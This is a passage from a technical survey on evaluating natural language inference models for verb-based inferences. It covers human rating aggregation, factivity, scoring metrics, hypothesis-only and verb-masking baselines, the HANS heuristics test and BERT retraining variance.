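Most researchers recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and screen people in advance. Ross and Pavlick required at least 100 approved tasks, a 98% approval rate and a location in a mainly English-speaking country. After collection, researchers remove people who seem not to have done the task properly. Degen and Tonhauser's certainty experiments excluded 34 of 300 participants with the slider and 164 of 600 with the yes/no answer. Their experiments on what follows from a sentence excluded 41 of 300 with the slider and 225 of 600, more than a third, with the yes/no answer. Researchers then score a model against the judgements of those who remain.

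Some exclusions can also remove real disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski computed the correlation between each pair of raters who had judged the same items, which averaged 0.48. They traced the unusually low correlations to 14 people and dropped them. A person who consistently took a minority reading of certain verbs would look much like a careless one on this measure. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also dropped 37 people with too few usable answers, though keeping them did not change the conclusions. Excluding people who fail control items with an obvious answer is safer, because they probably did not read the items.

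### From ten answers to one number

The simplest method is to code "yes" as 3, "maybe" as 0 and "no" as −3 and take the mean, as Jiang and de Marneffe did for MegaVeridicality2. In the example, the mean is (6 × 3 + 3 × 0 − 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.5.

The mean does not show how the answers are distributed. Five "yes" and five "maybe" also average 1.5, and so do seven "yes", one "maybe" and two "no". The first group agrees that the event probably happened, while two people in the second are sure that it did not. Jiang and de Marneffe found an extreme case among Ross and Pavlick's items. Three raters read "White ethnics have ceased to be the dominant force in urban life" and judged whether white ethnics were the dominant force. Their answers, rescaled to the same range, were −3, 1.5 and 3. The mean is 0.5, close to neutral, though no rater gave a neutral answer. Jiang and de Marneffe excluded 250 items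 on which at least two ratings had opposite signs.

The mean also ignores differences in how people use the answers. Some rarely say "maybe", and some say "yes" whenever an event seems likely. No annotator could rate all 3,938 sentences of MegaVeridicality2, so a sentence may score higher only because the people who rated it say "yes" more readily. White and colleagues therefore fitted an ordinal mixed model, which accounts for differences between annotators and treats the answers as ordered without assuming fixed distances between them.

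In its general form, such a model gives each sentence a value v and each annotator a personal shift a. Two cut-offs, c₁ and c₂, divide the scale into "no", "maybe" and "yes". With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the probabilities of the answers are:

- P(no) = σ(c₁ − v − a)
- P(no or maybe) = σ(c₂ − v − a)
- P(yes) = 1 − P(no or maybe)

The fitting procedure looks for the values, shifts and cut-offs that make the actual answers most probable. It also assumes that the shifts follow a bell curve around zero, to avoid assigning someone a large shift based on a few answers. Suppose the cut-offs are −0.9 and 0.9 and the sentence about declining has v = 1.3. People with different habits would then answer as follows.

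| Annotator | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| no personal shift | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| leans towards "yes" (a = 1) | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| leans towards "no" (a = −1) | 36% | 41% | 23% |

The model would give the sentence a lower value if the six "yes" answers came from people who lean towards "yes" than if they came from people who lean towards "no", even though the mean would be 1.5 in both cases.

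Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used a simpler correction. Within each batch of 20 items, they subtracted each person's mean rating and divided by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in how people use the slider, but it makes scores from different batches hard to compare. If most hypotheses in a batch are true, a score of zero means "true" rather than "unknown". This was acceptable for their study because they compared only ratings of the same item, but it would be a problem for a test of signatures, which depends on where zero lies.

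A sentence's published value may therefore depend on the normalisation method. White and colleagues give "Someone declined to do something" a value of −3.18, which is too low to be an average of answers between −3 and 3. A tester should check that two papers used the same normalisation before comparing their models' errors.

### What people conclude when strictly nothing follows

Ross and Pavlick's raters agreed fairly well. The rank correlation between one rater and the average of the other two was 0.78 for affirmative sentences and 0.74 for negated ones. Most verbs' average ratings were roughly what their signatures predict. For example, on a scale from −2 to 2, raters gave "David Plotz failed to change my mind" −2.0 and its negation 1.67, as expected of a −/+ verb.

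The exceptions were mostly verbs with an "o" in the signature. People treated many of these verbs' complements as true or false, a tendency that Ross and Pavlick call veridicality bias. Neutral verbs such as "think that" and "want to" behaved like weaker versions of "manage to", in that the complement seemed true in the affirmative sentence and false in the negated one. Raters scored the claim that most visitors linger in Formentera at 1.3 given "most visitors prefer to linger in Formentera" and at −1.3 given its negation, although visitors who prefer to linger may still have to leave.

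Implicature can explain much of this. When someone says "Ed did not refuse to participate", the hearer looks for a reason why the speaker mentioned a refusal, and the most likely reason is that Ed took part. Linguists have called such conclusions "invited inferences" since Geis and Zwicky wrote about them in 1971.

The bias persists in bleached sentences, which give the reader no topic to reason about. Jiang and de Marneffe report a mean of 2.1 for "A particular person didn't refuse to do a particular thing", against 2.0 for the natural sentence "The commission did not refuse to interpret it". They also fitted a regression that predicts the sign in a verb's signature from the mean rating, using 618 items from MegaVeridicality2 whose verbs have a known signature. Its predictions generally matched the signatures, but it often failed on the "o" cells. By their reported coefficients, an item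 with a mean of 1.5, like the one about declining, has about an 86% chance of being a "plus" and about a 13% chance of being an "o".

People also sometimes don't draw the conclusion expected from a verb's signature. "Pretend to" is −/−, but raters gave "Someone didn't pretend to have a particular thing" a score of 1.2, presumably because a person who was not pretending may really have had it. "Continue to" is +/+ in the list that Jiang and de Marneffe used, but "A particular person didn't continue to do a particular thing" averaged only 0.33. At least for these sentences, the dictionary entries seem more doubtful than the ratings.

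Ross and Pavlick used a regression to measure how much a verb's signature helps predict the rating of a particular sentence. The signature alone explained about 11% of the variance, while the identity of the verb explained about 72%. They concluded that context matters more than lexical meaning and that adding signature dictionaries to a system would help little. But the 72% suggests that most of the variation depends on the verb and that eight classes are too coarse to capture it. The o/o class is especially mixed, since it includes every verb that their dictionary lacked. Part of the gap also arises because 137 categories can fit data more easily than eight.

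Ratings still depend on context. Within each signature, they varied across sentences by at least two points on the four-point range. Ross and Pavlick tried other features, such as tense and whether the subject was "I", but none noticeably improved the prediction. A signature therefore predicts a verb's average rating over many sentences fairly well, but its rating in any single sentence poorly.

### Whether the factive verbs form a class

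A test that labels some verbs "factive" assumes that factive verbs differ in kind from others. Degen and Tonhauser examined this assumption in six experiments, combining 20 predicates with 20 complements each to make 400 combinations. Five of the predicates, "know", "discover", "reveal", "see" and "be annoyed", are usually classed as factive. The others range from "think" and "pretend" to predicates that linguists regard as sometimes factive, such as "acknowledge", "confirm" and "hear".

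They first measured projection, using questions of the form "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?" The ratings rose gradually from "pretend" to "be annoyed", without the clear gap between the five factive predicates and the rest that would be expected if, as on one definition, a predicate is factive when its complement is presupposed. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform" scored at least as high as "reveal" or "discover". Classifying predicates by their average rating would make the result depend on the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, "discover" averaged 0.78 and "see" 0.81, so a threshold of 0.75 would count both as factive, 0.8 only "see", and 0.85 neither. All 20 predicates, including "think" and "pretend", also projected more than an ordinary question does. The yes/no version showed the same pattern, as did their reanalysis of the CommitmentBank, MegaVeridicality and Ross and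 Pavlick's data.

Many linguists use a stricter definition, on which the complement must be both presupposed and entailed. The remaining four experiments tested entailment, two of them by asking whether the complement follows from a true statement. The control items had conclusions that certainly follow, such as "Frederick solved the problem" from "Frederick managed to solve the problem". On the slider, only "be right" and "prove" matched the controls. With yes/no answers, "know", "see", "discover" and "confirm" also matched them.

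In the other two experiments, participants judged whether it is contradictory to assert the sentence and deny the complement, as in "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't". On the slider, they rated all 20 predicates as less contradictory than the contradictory controls, such as "Madison laughed loudly and she didn't laugh". No predicate matched the controls consistently across the four entailment experiments.

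The results of the slider experiments on projection and on what follows from a sentence, if taken literally, would make "be right" and "prove" the best examples of factive predicates, even though their complements were among the least projective. Degen and Tonhauser conclude that there is little evidence for a sharply defined class of factive predicates.

But their criterion for entailment is strict. A predicate failed if its ratings were reliably lower than those of the controls, and with several hundred participants a small difference is enough. "Reveal" failed on the slider despite an average rating of 0.9 out of 1. Participants may also have thought of unusual uses, such as saying that everyone "knew" that stress caused ulcers until two doctors proved otherwise. The experiments do show that the verbs on a list of factives differ considerably from one another, but it is harder to tell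 from average ratings whether factive verbs form a distinct class.

Kane and colleagues sorted verbs into classes by the inferences people draw from them about whether the complement is true and what the subject believes and wants. They chose the fifteen classes that best predicted which frames each verb occurs in. Several classes, mainly of emotion verbs such as "love" and "hate", behaved as factives, while "know" and "realize" belonged to classes with weaker inferences. The analysis allowed for differences between annotators, so those differences cannot explain why "know" came out weaker.

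### Averages that match nobody's reading

An average rating between the extremes may mean that every reader is fairly sure the complement is true, or that some readers are certain of it and others are not. Grove and White (2026), in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*, illustrate such a split with "My uncle is running the race". Asked how likely it is, on a scale of 1 to 10, that the uncle has good managerial skills, people who think he is competing might answer 2, and people who think he is organising the event might answer 8. The average would be about 5, which describes neither group.

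Grove and White tested whether factive inferences behave in this way. They used ratings from an earlier experiment by Degen and Tonhauser, in which each question came with a background fact that made the complement either more or less likely. For "Sophia got a tattoo", the fact was either that Sophia is a hipster or that she is a fashion model. Let v be the probability that a reader takes the verb factively on a given occasion, and w the probability that the complement is true given the background fact.

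- If factivity is discrete, a reader who takes the verb factively is certain of the complement, and any other reader falls back on w. With v = 0.6 and w = 0.2, about 60% of ratings lie near 1 and 40% near 0.2.
- If factivity is graded, each reader combines the two sources into one degree of certainty, v + (1 − v)w. With the same numbers, all ratings lie near 0.68.

The average is 0.68 in both cases, so only the individual ratings can distinguish the hypotheses. Grove and White fitted discrete and graded statistical models and compared how well they predicted the ratings, with a penalty for complexity. The discrete models did better on the original data, on a replication and on two further datasets with a modified method. But when people used only background facts to rate how likely it was that Sophia got a tattoo, the graded model fitted better, because many ratings lay away from the ends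 of the scale.

This is a good reply to the claim that graded averages rule out discrete meanings, but it does not restore the traditional list of factive verbs. Grove and White point out that even if each use of a verb is either factive or not, it does not follow that some verbs are always factive. Course notes on Grove's website, *Exploring additional dimensions*, describe "know" and "discover" as very likely to receive a factive reading, "think" and "say" as unlikely to, and "confirm" and "prove" as in between. On this view, a verb has a probability of being factive, and readers differ in which reading they take.

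Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked for splits in readers' judgements across NLI data generally. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair. After exclusions, 496 pairs remained, with 39 ratings each on average. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and used the rest to fit both a single bell curve and a mixture of as many bell curves as the data seemed to need. They then checked which fit better predicted the ten ratings.

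One curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs. For about 20%, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped predict unseen ratings. Careless answers would not produce that result, because they would not cluster in the same place among new raters. One of the divided pairs, from MegaVeridicality, used the verb "confess that", and raters disagreed about whether confessing that something happened establishes that it did.

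Raters did not agree more when they had more context. In a follow-up, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters pairs of single words, the same words in sentences, or the same words in a whole paragraph, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, which could account for some of the increase. But tiredness should scatter the ratings rather than divide them into groups, and the study's measure of this division also rose between words and sentences, from 0.11 to 0.21, though not between sentences and paragraphs. The items tested substitutions of nouns and other words, not clause-embedding verbs, so they are weak evidence about signatures, but they do suggest that a longer passage would not settle every doubtful item.

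### Sentence meaning or speaker meaning

If readers and signatures disagree about "didn't decline to", someone has to decide which a model should follow. The issue arose with the first NLI datasets. The organisers of the PASCAL challenge said that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected in 2005 that this definition was too loose, and that it should limit the use of world knowledge and distinguish entailments from implicatures. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should be natural for untrained people, and that programs should model the inferences people actually make.

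Ross and Pavlick describe the two positions as concerned with sentence meaning and speaker meaning. Sentence meaning is what follows from the words and grammar in any context, and it is what a signature records. Speaker meaning is what a reader may take the speaker to be conveying on a particular occasion. Ross and Pavlick adopted the speaker-meaning position, so they counted a model as successful if it reproduced human ratings, including the veridicality bias.

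The choice of annotators and instructions determines what counts as a model error. FactBank, a corpus of news sentences marked for the factuality of each event, used annotators with linguistic training and told them not to use world knowledge or the surrounding text. They marked events reported with "say" as neutral, since people can say false things. When other researchers gave some of the same sentences to untrained readers with few instructions, the readers often marked these events as having happened. Jiang and de Marneffe trained a model on several datasets, most of them rated by untrained readers, and tested it on FactBank. In 44% of its errors, FactBank labelled a reported event as neutral and the model predicted that it had happened. Different annotators might have called many of these predictions correct.

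There are good reasons to prefer sentence meaning in a test of lexicosyntactic inference. If readers' ratings are the standard, a model that always guesses that the event happened would get credit for "didn't decline to" without having learned anything about the verb. Labelling by sentence meaning also separates what a speaker is committed to from what she can still take back, which matters when reading a contract or a witness statement.

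But experts disagree too. Degen and Tonhauser cite one linguist who takes "Mary has informed her parents that she's pregnant" to entail that she is pregnant, while others point to "Doctors falsely informed my parents that I was dying" as evidence that "inform" has no such entailment. Strict labels also differ from the answers most readers would give. A news summariser would be of little use if it reported everything that somebody merely "said" as unknown.

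The two targets mostly agree on the cells with a plus or a minus but differ on the cells with an "o", so it makes sense to score the "o" cells separately and against both targets. Comparing a model only with the average rating can mislead here. The average for the sentence about declining is 1.5, so a model that answers 0, the strictly correct value, has the same error of 1.5 as a model that answers 3, meaning certainty that the person did the thing.

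### Scoring the model

Four measures are common. Here h is the human rating of an item, m is the model's score, and n is the number of items.

- Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's label is the same as the human label. It requires labels such as entailment, neutral and contradiction.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two numbers, (1/n) Σ|h − m|. Zero is perfect, and on a scale from −3 to 3 the worst possible value is 6.
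- Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots m against h. It is Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) divided by √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²), where h̄ and m̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect rising line.
- Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It is 1 whenever the model puts the items in the same order as people do, however uneven the steps.

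An event factuality model outputs a number directly, while an NLI model outputs a probability for each of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. To compare these probabilities with human ratings, Ross and Pavlick used P(entailment) − P(contradiction), which runs from −1 to 1. If a model gives "didn't decline to" an entailment probability of 0.6, neutral 0.3 and contradiction 0.1, the score is 0.5, or 1.5 on a scale from −3 to 3. Like an average of human answers, this score can be the same for very different sets of probabilities. A model gets 0 if it is certain of "neutral", but also if it gives entailment and contradiction 0.5 each.

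Neither correlation is affected by the scale or zero point of a model's predictions. In the invented example below, Model A ranks five items correctly but gives them all scores in a narrow positive range. Model B gives the answers that the signatures predict.

| Sentence | Human rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone managed to do something | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Someone didn't decline to do something | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
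| Someone wanted to do something | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Someone didn't manage to do something | −2.5 | 0.9 | −3 |
| Someone refused to do something | −3.0 | 0.7 | −3 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.88 | 0.50 |

Model A has the higher value on both correlations, but it gives a positive score to "Someone refused to do something", which implies that the refused action probably happened. This problem shows up in its mean absolute error. Correlation is still useful when a model learned its scale from a different dataset, because a shifted zero may then come from the training data rather than from a failure to tell verbs apart.

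Absolute error can also make a model look better than it is when most ratings are nearly the same. In MEANTIME, a set of news articles, nearly all events happened and most ratings are close to 3. A program that always answered 3 would have a small error without having learned anything about verbs. One version of Jiang and de Marneffe's model had a lower mean absolute error on MEANTIME than on MegaVeridicality2 (0.33 against 0.51), but its predictions also correlated less well with the human ratings (0.56 against 0.88). Jiang and de Marneffe reported both measures for this reason and considered the correlation more informative.

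A correlation over a whole dataset depends mostly on whether the model separates the clear pluses from the clear minuses. A model can do that and still get every "o" wrong, so the tester should also report the error for each signature and polarity. Human agreement gives a rough standard for comparison. Ross and Pavlick found a correlation of 0.78 between one person's judgements and the average of two others', so a model that reaches 0.78 against an average agrees with people about as well as a single rater does. A model can score higher than this when the average includes more people, because that average contains less noise and is easier to predict.

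### What three labels lose

Computing accuracy from graded ratings requires dividing the scale into three parts. Ross and Pavlick divided their range from −2 to 2 into equal thirds at −2/3 and 2/3, which corresponds to −1 and 1 on the scale from −3 to 3. In the invented table, the human labels become entailment, entailment, neutral, contradiction and contradiction. Model A gets two of the five right and Model B gets four. This is closer to the desired result than the correlations were.

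Much of the information is lost, however. "Managed to", at 3.0, and "didn't decline to", at 1.5, now have the same label, though one is an entailment and the other an invited inference. Model B is marked wrong on only one item, and its answer there was strictly correct. Near the cutoffs, one person's answer can also change a label. If one of the ten people had answered "no" instead of "yes" to the sentence about declining, the average would have dropped from 1.5 to 0.9 and the label would have changed from entailment to neutral.

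With three raters, many average scores fall exactly on the boundary between two labels, so the rule for handling these cases can affect the results. Ross and Pavlick label a score of exactly 2/3 as entailment but a score of exactly −2/3 as neutral. Ratings of 1, 1 and 0 therefore produce an entailment, while ratings of −1, −1 and 0 produce a neutral item rather than a contradiction.

When Jiang and de Marneffe recast the CommitmentBank, they assigned a label only if at least 80% of the judgements agreed. This avoids such accidents but removes items with less agreement. The sentence about declining, with six positive answers out of ten, would have no label.

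Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose keeping all the answers and asking the model to predict how people divide. The prediction can be scored by cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the share of people who chose each answer and q is the probability the model gave it. The score is lowest, and therefore best, when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. For the ten answers, split 60% "yes", 30% "maybe" and 10% "no", a model that gives these same probabilities scores 0.90 (using natural logarithms). One that gives "yes" 0.9, "maybe" 0.08 and "no" 0.02 scores 1.21. Both would count as correct on accuracy, since both give the highest probability to "yes", the most common answer.

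Learning to predict the majority label does not teach a model how human judgements are divided. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT on each of their five datasets and compared its probabilities with the human ratings on pairs where it predicted the majority label correctly. The probabilities differed from the proportions of human ratings for each label by much more than chance variation could explain. BERT gave one label a high probability on some pairs that divided people, and spread its probability across labels on some pairs where people agreed.

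Scoring a model against the full distribution of human answers takes many more ratings per item than most datasets have. With ten answers, the estimated share of people who say "yes" has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Ross and Pavlick collected three ratings per item, so the only split their data can show is two against one.

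## Ruling out answers reached by shortcut

A model can agree with human judgements without using the verb. Suppose it answers "entailment" to every affirmative premise and "contradiction" to every premise that contains "not". Both answers are right for "manage to", whether or not the model knows what "manage" means. Each of the nine signatures has an affirmative and a negated cell, and this rule gets six of the 18 cells right, no more than guessing among three labels would. A test with equal numbers of all nine signatures would expose the rule, but few tests are balanced like this. In Ross and Pavlick's data, leaving out the verbs marked o/o, the rule agrees with the signature on 520 of 1,126 pairs, or 46%, because 70% of the affirmative sentences there have a plus.

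Rules like this, known as shortcuts, produce right answers on a particular test but not in general. A tester can rule one out by removing the information the model ought to need and checking that the score falls, or by adding items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Answering from the hypothesis alone

The simplest shortcut ignores the premise. In SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets often used to train NLI models, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits left clues to the label, which they called annotation artefacts. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer than the premise (there are at least three people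 on the dock), the neutral one adds a purpose (she is providing for her family), and the contradictory one contains "not". They trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels, and it still did well.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated this on ten datasets. On six of them the classifier clearly beat the usual baseline of always guessing the most common label. In November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a classifier on only the single words and word pairs of the hypotheses, and it still labelled 54.3% of MultiNLI's evaluation pairs correctly, against 33% for guessing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed when language models write the hypotheses.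 Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so the models may share biases of their own.

Tests of clause-embedding verbs vary in how well they guard against shortcuts. In a bleached dataset the hypotheses are almost identical, so they give no clue to the answer. Ross and Pavlick negate premises but keep the hypotheses the same, so a hypothesis-only classifier must give the same answer to the original and negated pairs. It can get at most one right for "manage to", where negation changes the correct answer, but it can get both right for factive and neutral verbs, which make up most of the data. The CommitmentBank has no such pairs, so it most needs a hypothesis-only control.

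Test sets that a program generates to be difficult also need a hypothesis-only check. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) put hypotheses into the passive and swapped subject and object to test whether models attend to word order. Many of the resulting hypotheses were absurd, such as a woman being used by a large umbrella. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis, trained on data that included such items, recognised 95.98% of them as contradictions. When they swapped the names of two people instead, the classifier's accuracy on the swapped items fell to 15.94%.

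### Answering without the verb

Masking the embedding verb, an idea White and colleagues took from hypothesis-only baselines, tests whether a model uses that verb. The tester replaces the verb with a symbol for an unknown word, so that "Someone refused to do something" becomes "Someone [unknown] to do something", and runs the model again. The frame and the polarity remain. If the score hardly changes, the model was not using the verb, or got nothing from it that the frame did not already supply. In White and colleagues' 2018 test, only one of three recurrent networks did significantly better with the verb than without it.

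A model can legitimately score above chance with the verb masked, since the frame carries some information, so the useful figure is the difference between the masked and unmasked scores. The masked score can also be too low, because a model given damaged input may default to one answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns from MultiNLI pairs, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the items, up from 52%. They corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring label. The model kept 22% of its accuracy margin over chance without the correction and 49% with it. A tester who masks verbs should make the same correction or train a second copy of the model on masked sentences.

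Even a model that uses the verb may only be recalling how people rated it. When training and test sentences come from the same dataset, the model may see "refuse to" several times in training, always with low ratings, and then predict a low rating for every new sentence with "refuse to". A baseline can do the same without any neural network:

1. For each test sentence, find the training sentences with the same verb, frame and polarity, and predict the mean of their human ratings.
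2. If there are none, use the training sentences with the same verb and polarity.
3. If there are still none, use those with the same verb, and failing that, those with the same polarity.

For the CommitmentBank, Jiang and de Marneffe computed what they call the expected inference of an item by averaging human judgements over items with the same verb and type of environment, such as a question or an if-clause. They then used it in a regression on BERT's errors. These means can also serve as a baseline, since they indicate how well a lookup table of verbs and environments would score. If a model scores no higher, its score is no evidence that it does more than such a lookup.

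No two sentences in MegaVeridicality2 share verb, frame and polarity, so the baseline always starts from the second step, which ignores the frame. For "Someone forgot to do something", it would average in "Someone forgot that something happened". The first has a rating near −3 and the second presumably has one near 3, so the prediction could land anywhere between them. The baseline is therefore weak on verbs whose inference depends on the frame, and a model that beats it on "forget" and "remember" has learned something about frames. On a dataset like Ross and Pavlick's, with around ten sentences for most verbs, the first step usually succeeds and the baseline is much harder to beat.

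The stricter control is to exclude some verbs from the training data. For those verbs, the baseline can use only polarity, while a pretrained model can still use what it learned about them from ordinary text.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

In most NLI tests of clause-embedding verbs, the hypothesis is the verb's complement, so all its words are in the premise. For example, "The president remembered that the actors performed" contains the whole hypothesis "The actors performed". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will judge the complement to be entailed whatever the verb.

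*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test for this kind of shortcut. It targets three rules of thumb (lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent), each a special case of the one before it.

| Heuristic | The premise entails ... | Pair where this is right | Pair where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made up of its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
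| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer. → The doctor believed the lawyer. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | The doctor believed the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |

"Believe" appears in two of the wrong pairs, which are wrong for different reasons. One is wrong because of its grammar. A doctor who believes that the lawyer saw the officer need not believe the lawyer, since "the lawyer" is the subject of the embedded clause, not the object of "believed". In the last pair, the answer depends on the verb, because "know" and "believe" take the same kind of clause.

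McCoy and colleagues expected models to pick up these rules because they usually give the right label in MultiNLI. In its training data, 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap are labelled entailment and only 261 are not. For constituents, the figures are 1,004 and 58. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can get these right by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds such a negation. Together, these two shortcuts make up the rule for "manage to" described earlier.

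HANS has 30 templates, each used to generate 1,000 sentence pairs. For each of the three heuristics, five templates produce pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. The nouns and verbs make sense in any arrangement, so a model can't spot a false hypothesis by its absurdity. For the templates that depend on particular verb frames, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant frame in MultiNLI's training data. The labels are entailment and non-entailment, and a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions both count as non-entailment.

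They trained four models on MultiNLI: one that ignores word order (DA), a recurrent network (ESIM), a network that follows the sentence's parse tree (SPINN) and BERT. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
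| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time on HANS, so its average over the six columns is about 55%, close to what guessing would give. Any report of HANS results should therefore give accuracy separately for the examples where the correct answer is "entailment" and those where it isn't.

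People did not make the same mistakes. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, and three linguists who had not seen HANS before scored 97%. The crowd workers' figures come from the 95 who answered all ten control items correctly, after McCoy and colleagues discarded another 105.

The HANS templates most relevant to lexicosyntactic inference put a clause under a verb. BERT accepted 99% of the clauses that do follow, as in "The president remembered that the actors performed", but rejected only 22% of those that do not, as in "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", so it treated "said" nearly like "remembered". HANS cannot test signatures in much more detail, because its two labels merge a minus with an "o" and none of its templates negates the embedding verb. A model could pass these templates with a list of verbs sorted into two groups.

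### Retraining the same model

The HANS score of a single fine-tuned BERT model is weak evidence of how BERT performs in general. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and in the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
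|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Clause under a verb, not entailed | 2% | 17% | 42% |
| Clause under a verb, entailed | 93% | 99% | 100% |

The share of unsupported clauses under verbs that BERT rejects ranged from 2% in the worst run to 42% in the best, and a researcher could not have told from a run's MultiNLI score where it fell in that range. The authors' explanation is that many solutions fit the training data equally well, and chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and others, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the runs that did relatively well on the overlap items and the runs that followed the heuristic lie in separate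 basins, which are regions of low training error separated by settings with higher error.

The instability persists in *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts automatically. Its ordinary BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the non-entailed overlap items. Training BERT to avoid the shortcuts the method found raised the second score to 54.3%, but also widened the spread to ±18.9 points.

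### Adding syntactic examples to the training data

BERT might fail on HANS because it has not learned the relevant grammar, or because nothing in MultiNLI teaches it to use that grammar for inference. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which. They took sentences from MultiNLI, swapped the subject and object, and added each original and its swapped version to the training data as a non-entailed pair. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". If BERT already had the grammar, a few such examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

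Adding 1,215 pairs to the 297,000 in the training data raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences did not have this effect.

| Construction in HANS (not entailed) | Without added examples | With added inversions |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 41% | 89% |
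| Relative clause | 33% | 83% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary" | 2% | 50% |
| Passive | 1% | 13% |

The gain on passives was small, so Min and colleagues concluded that BERT may not represent passives adequately. BERT also got worse on pairs with overlapping words where the first sentence does entail the second, which suggests that part of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often.

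Clauses under verbs show the same problem more clearly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had already added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, and BERT then got every HANS category right, but it could have memorised the templates. They therefore repeated the training with some templates left out. When the added data contained no clauses under verbs, BERT rejected 98% of the clauses that do not follow, up from 22%, but also 57% of those that do follow, up from 1%. The gap between the two kinds of verb grew from 21 to 41 points, so BERT did distinguish them better, but the bigger change was that it rejected embedded clauses of both kinds more often. A test using only "say" and "believe", whose clauses do not follow, would have shown near-perfect accuracy.

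### The heuristics in large language models

Prompted models do better on HANS, though most published scores are for models that are no longer the strongest. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS without any training examples. The paper's own BERT models averaged 52% on HANS, and earlier work had put GPT-3.5 at 75%. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MultiNLI score to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often, which helps on HANS.

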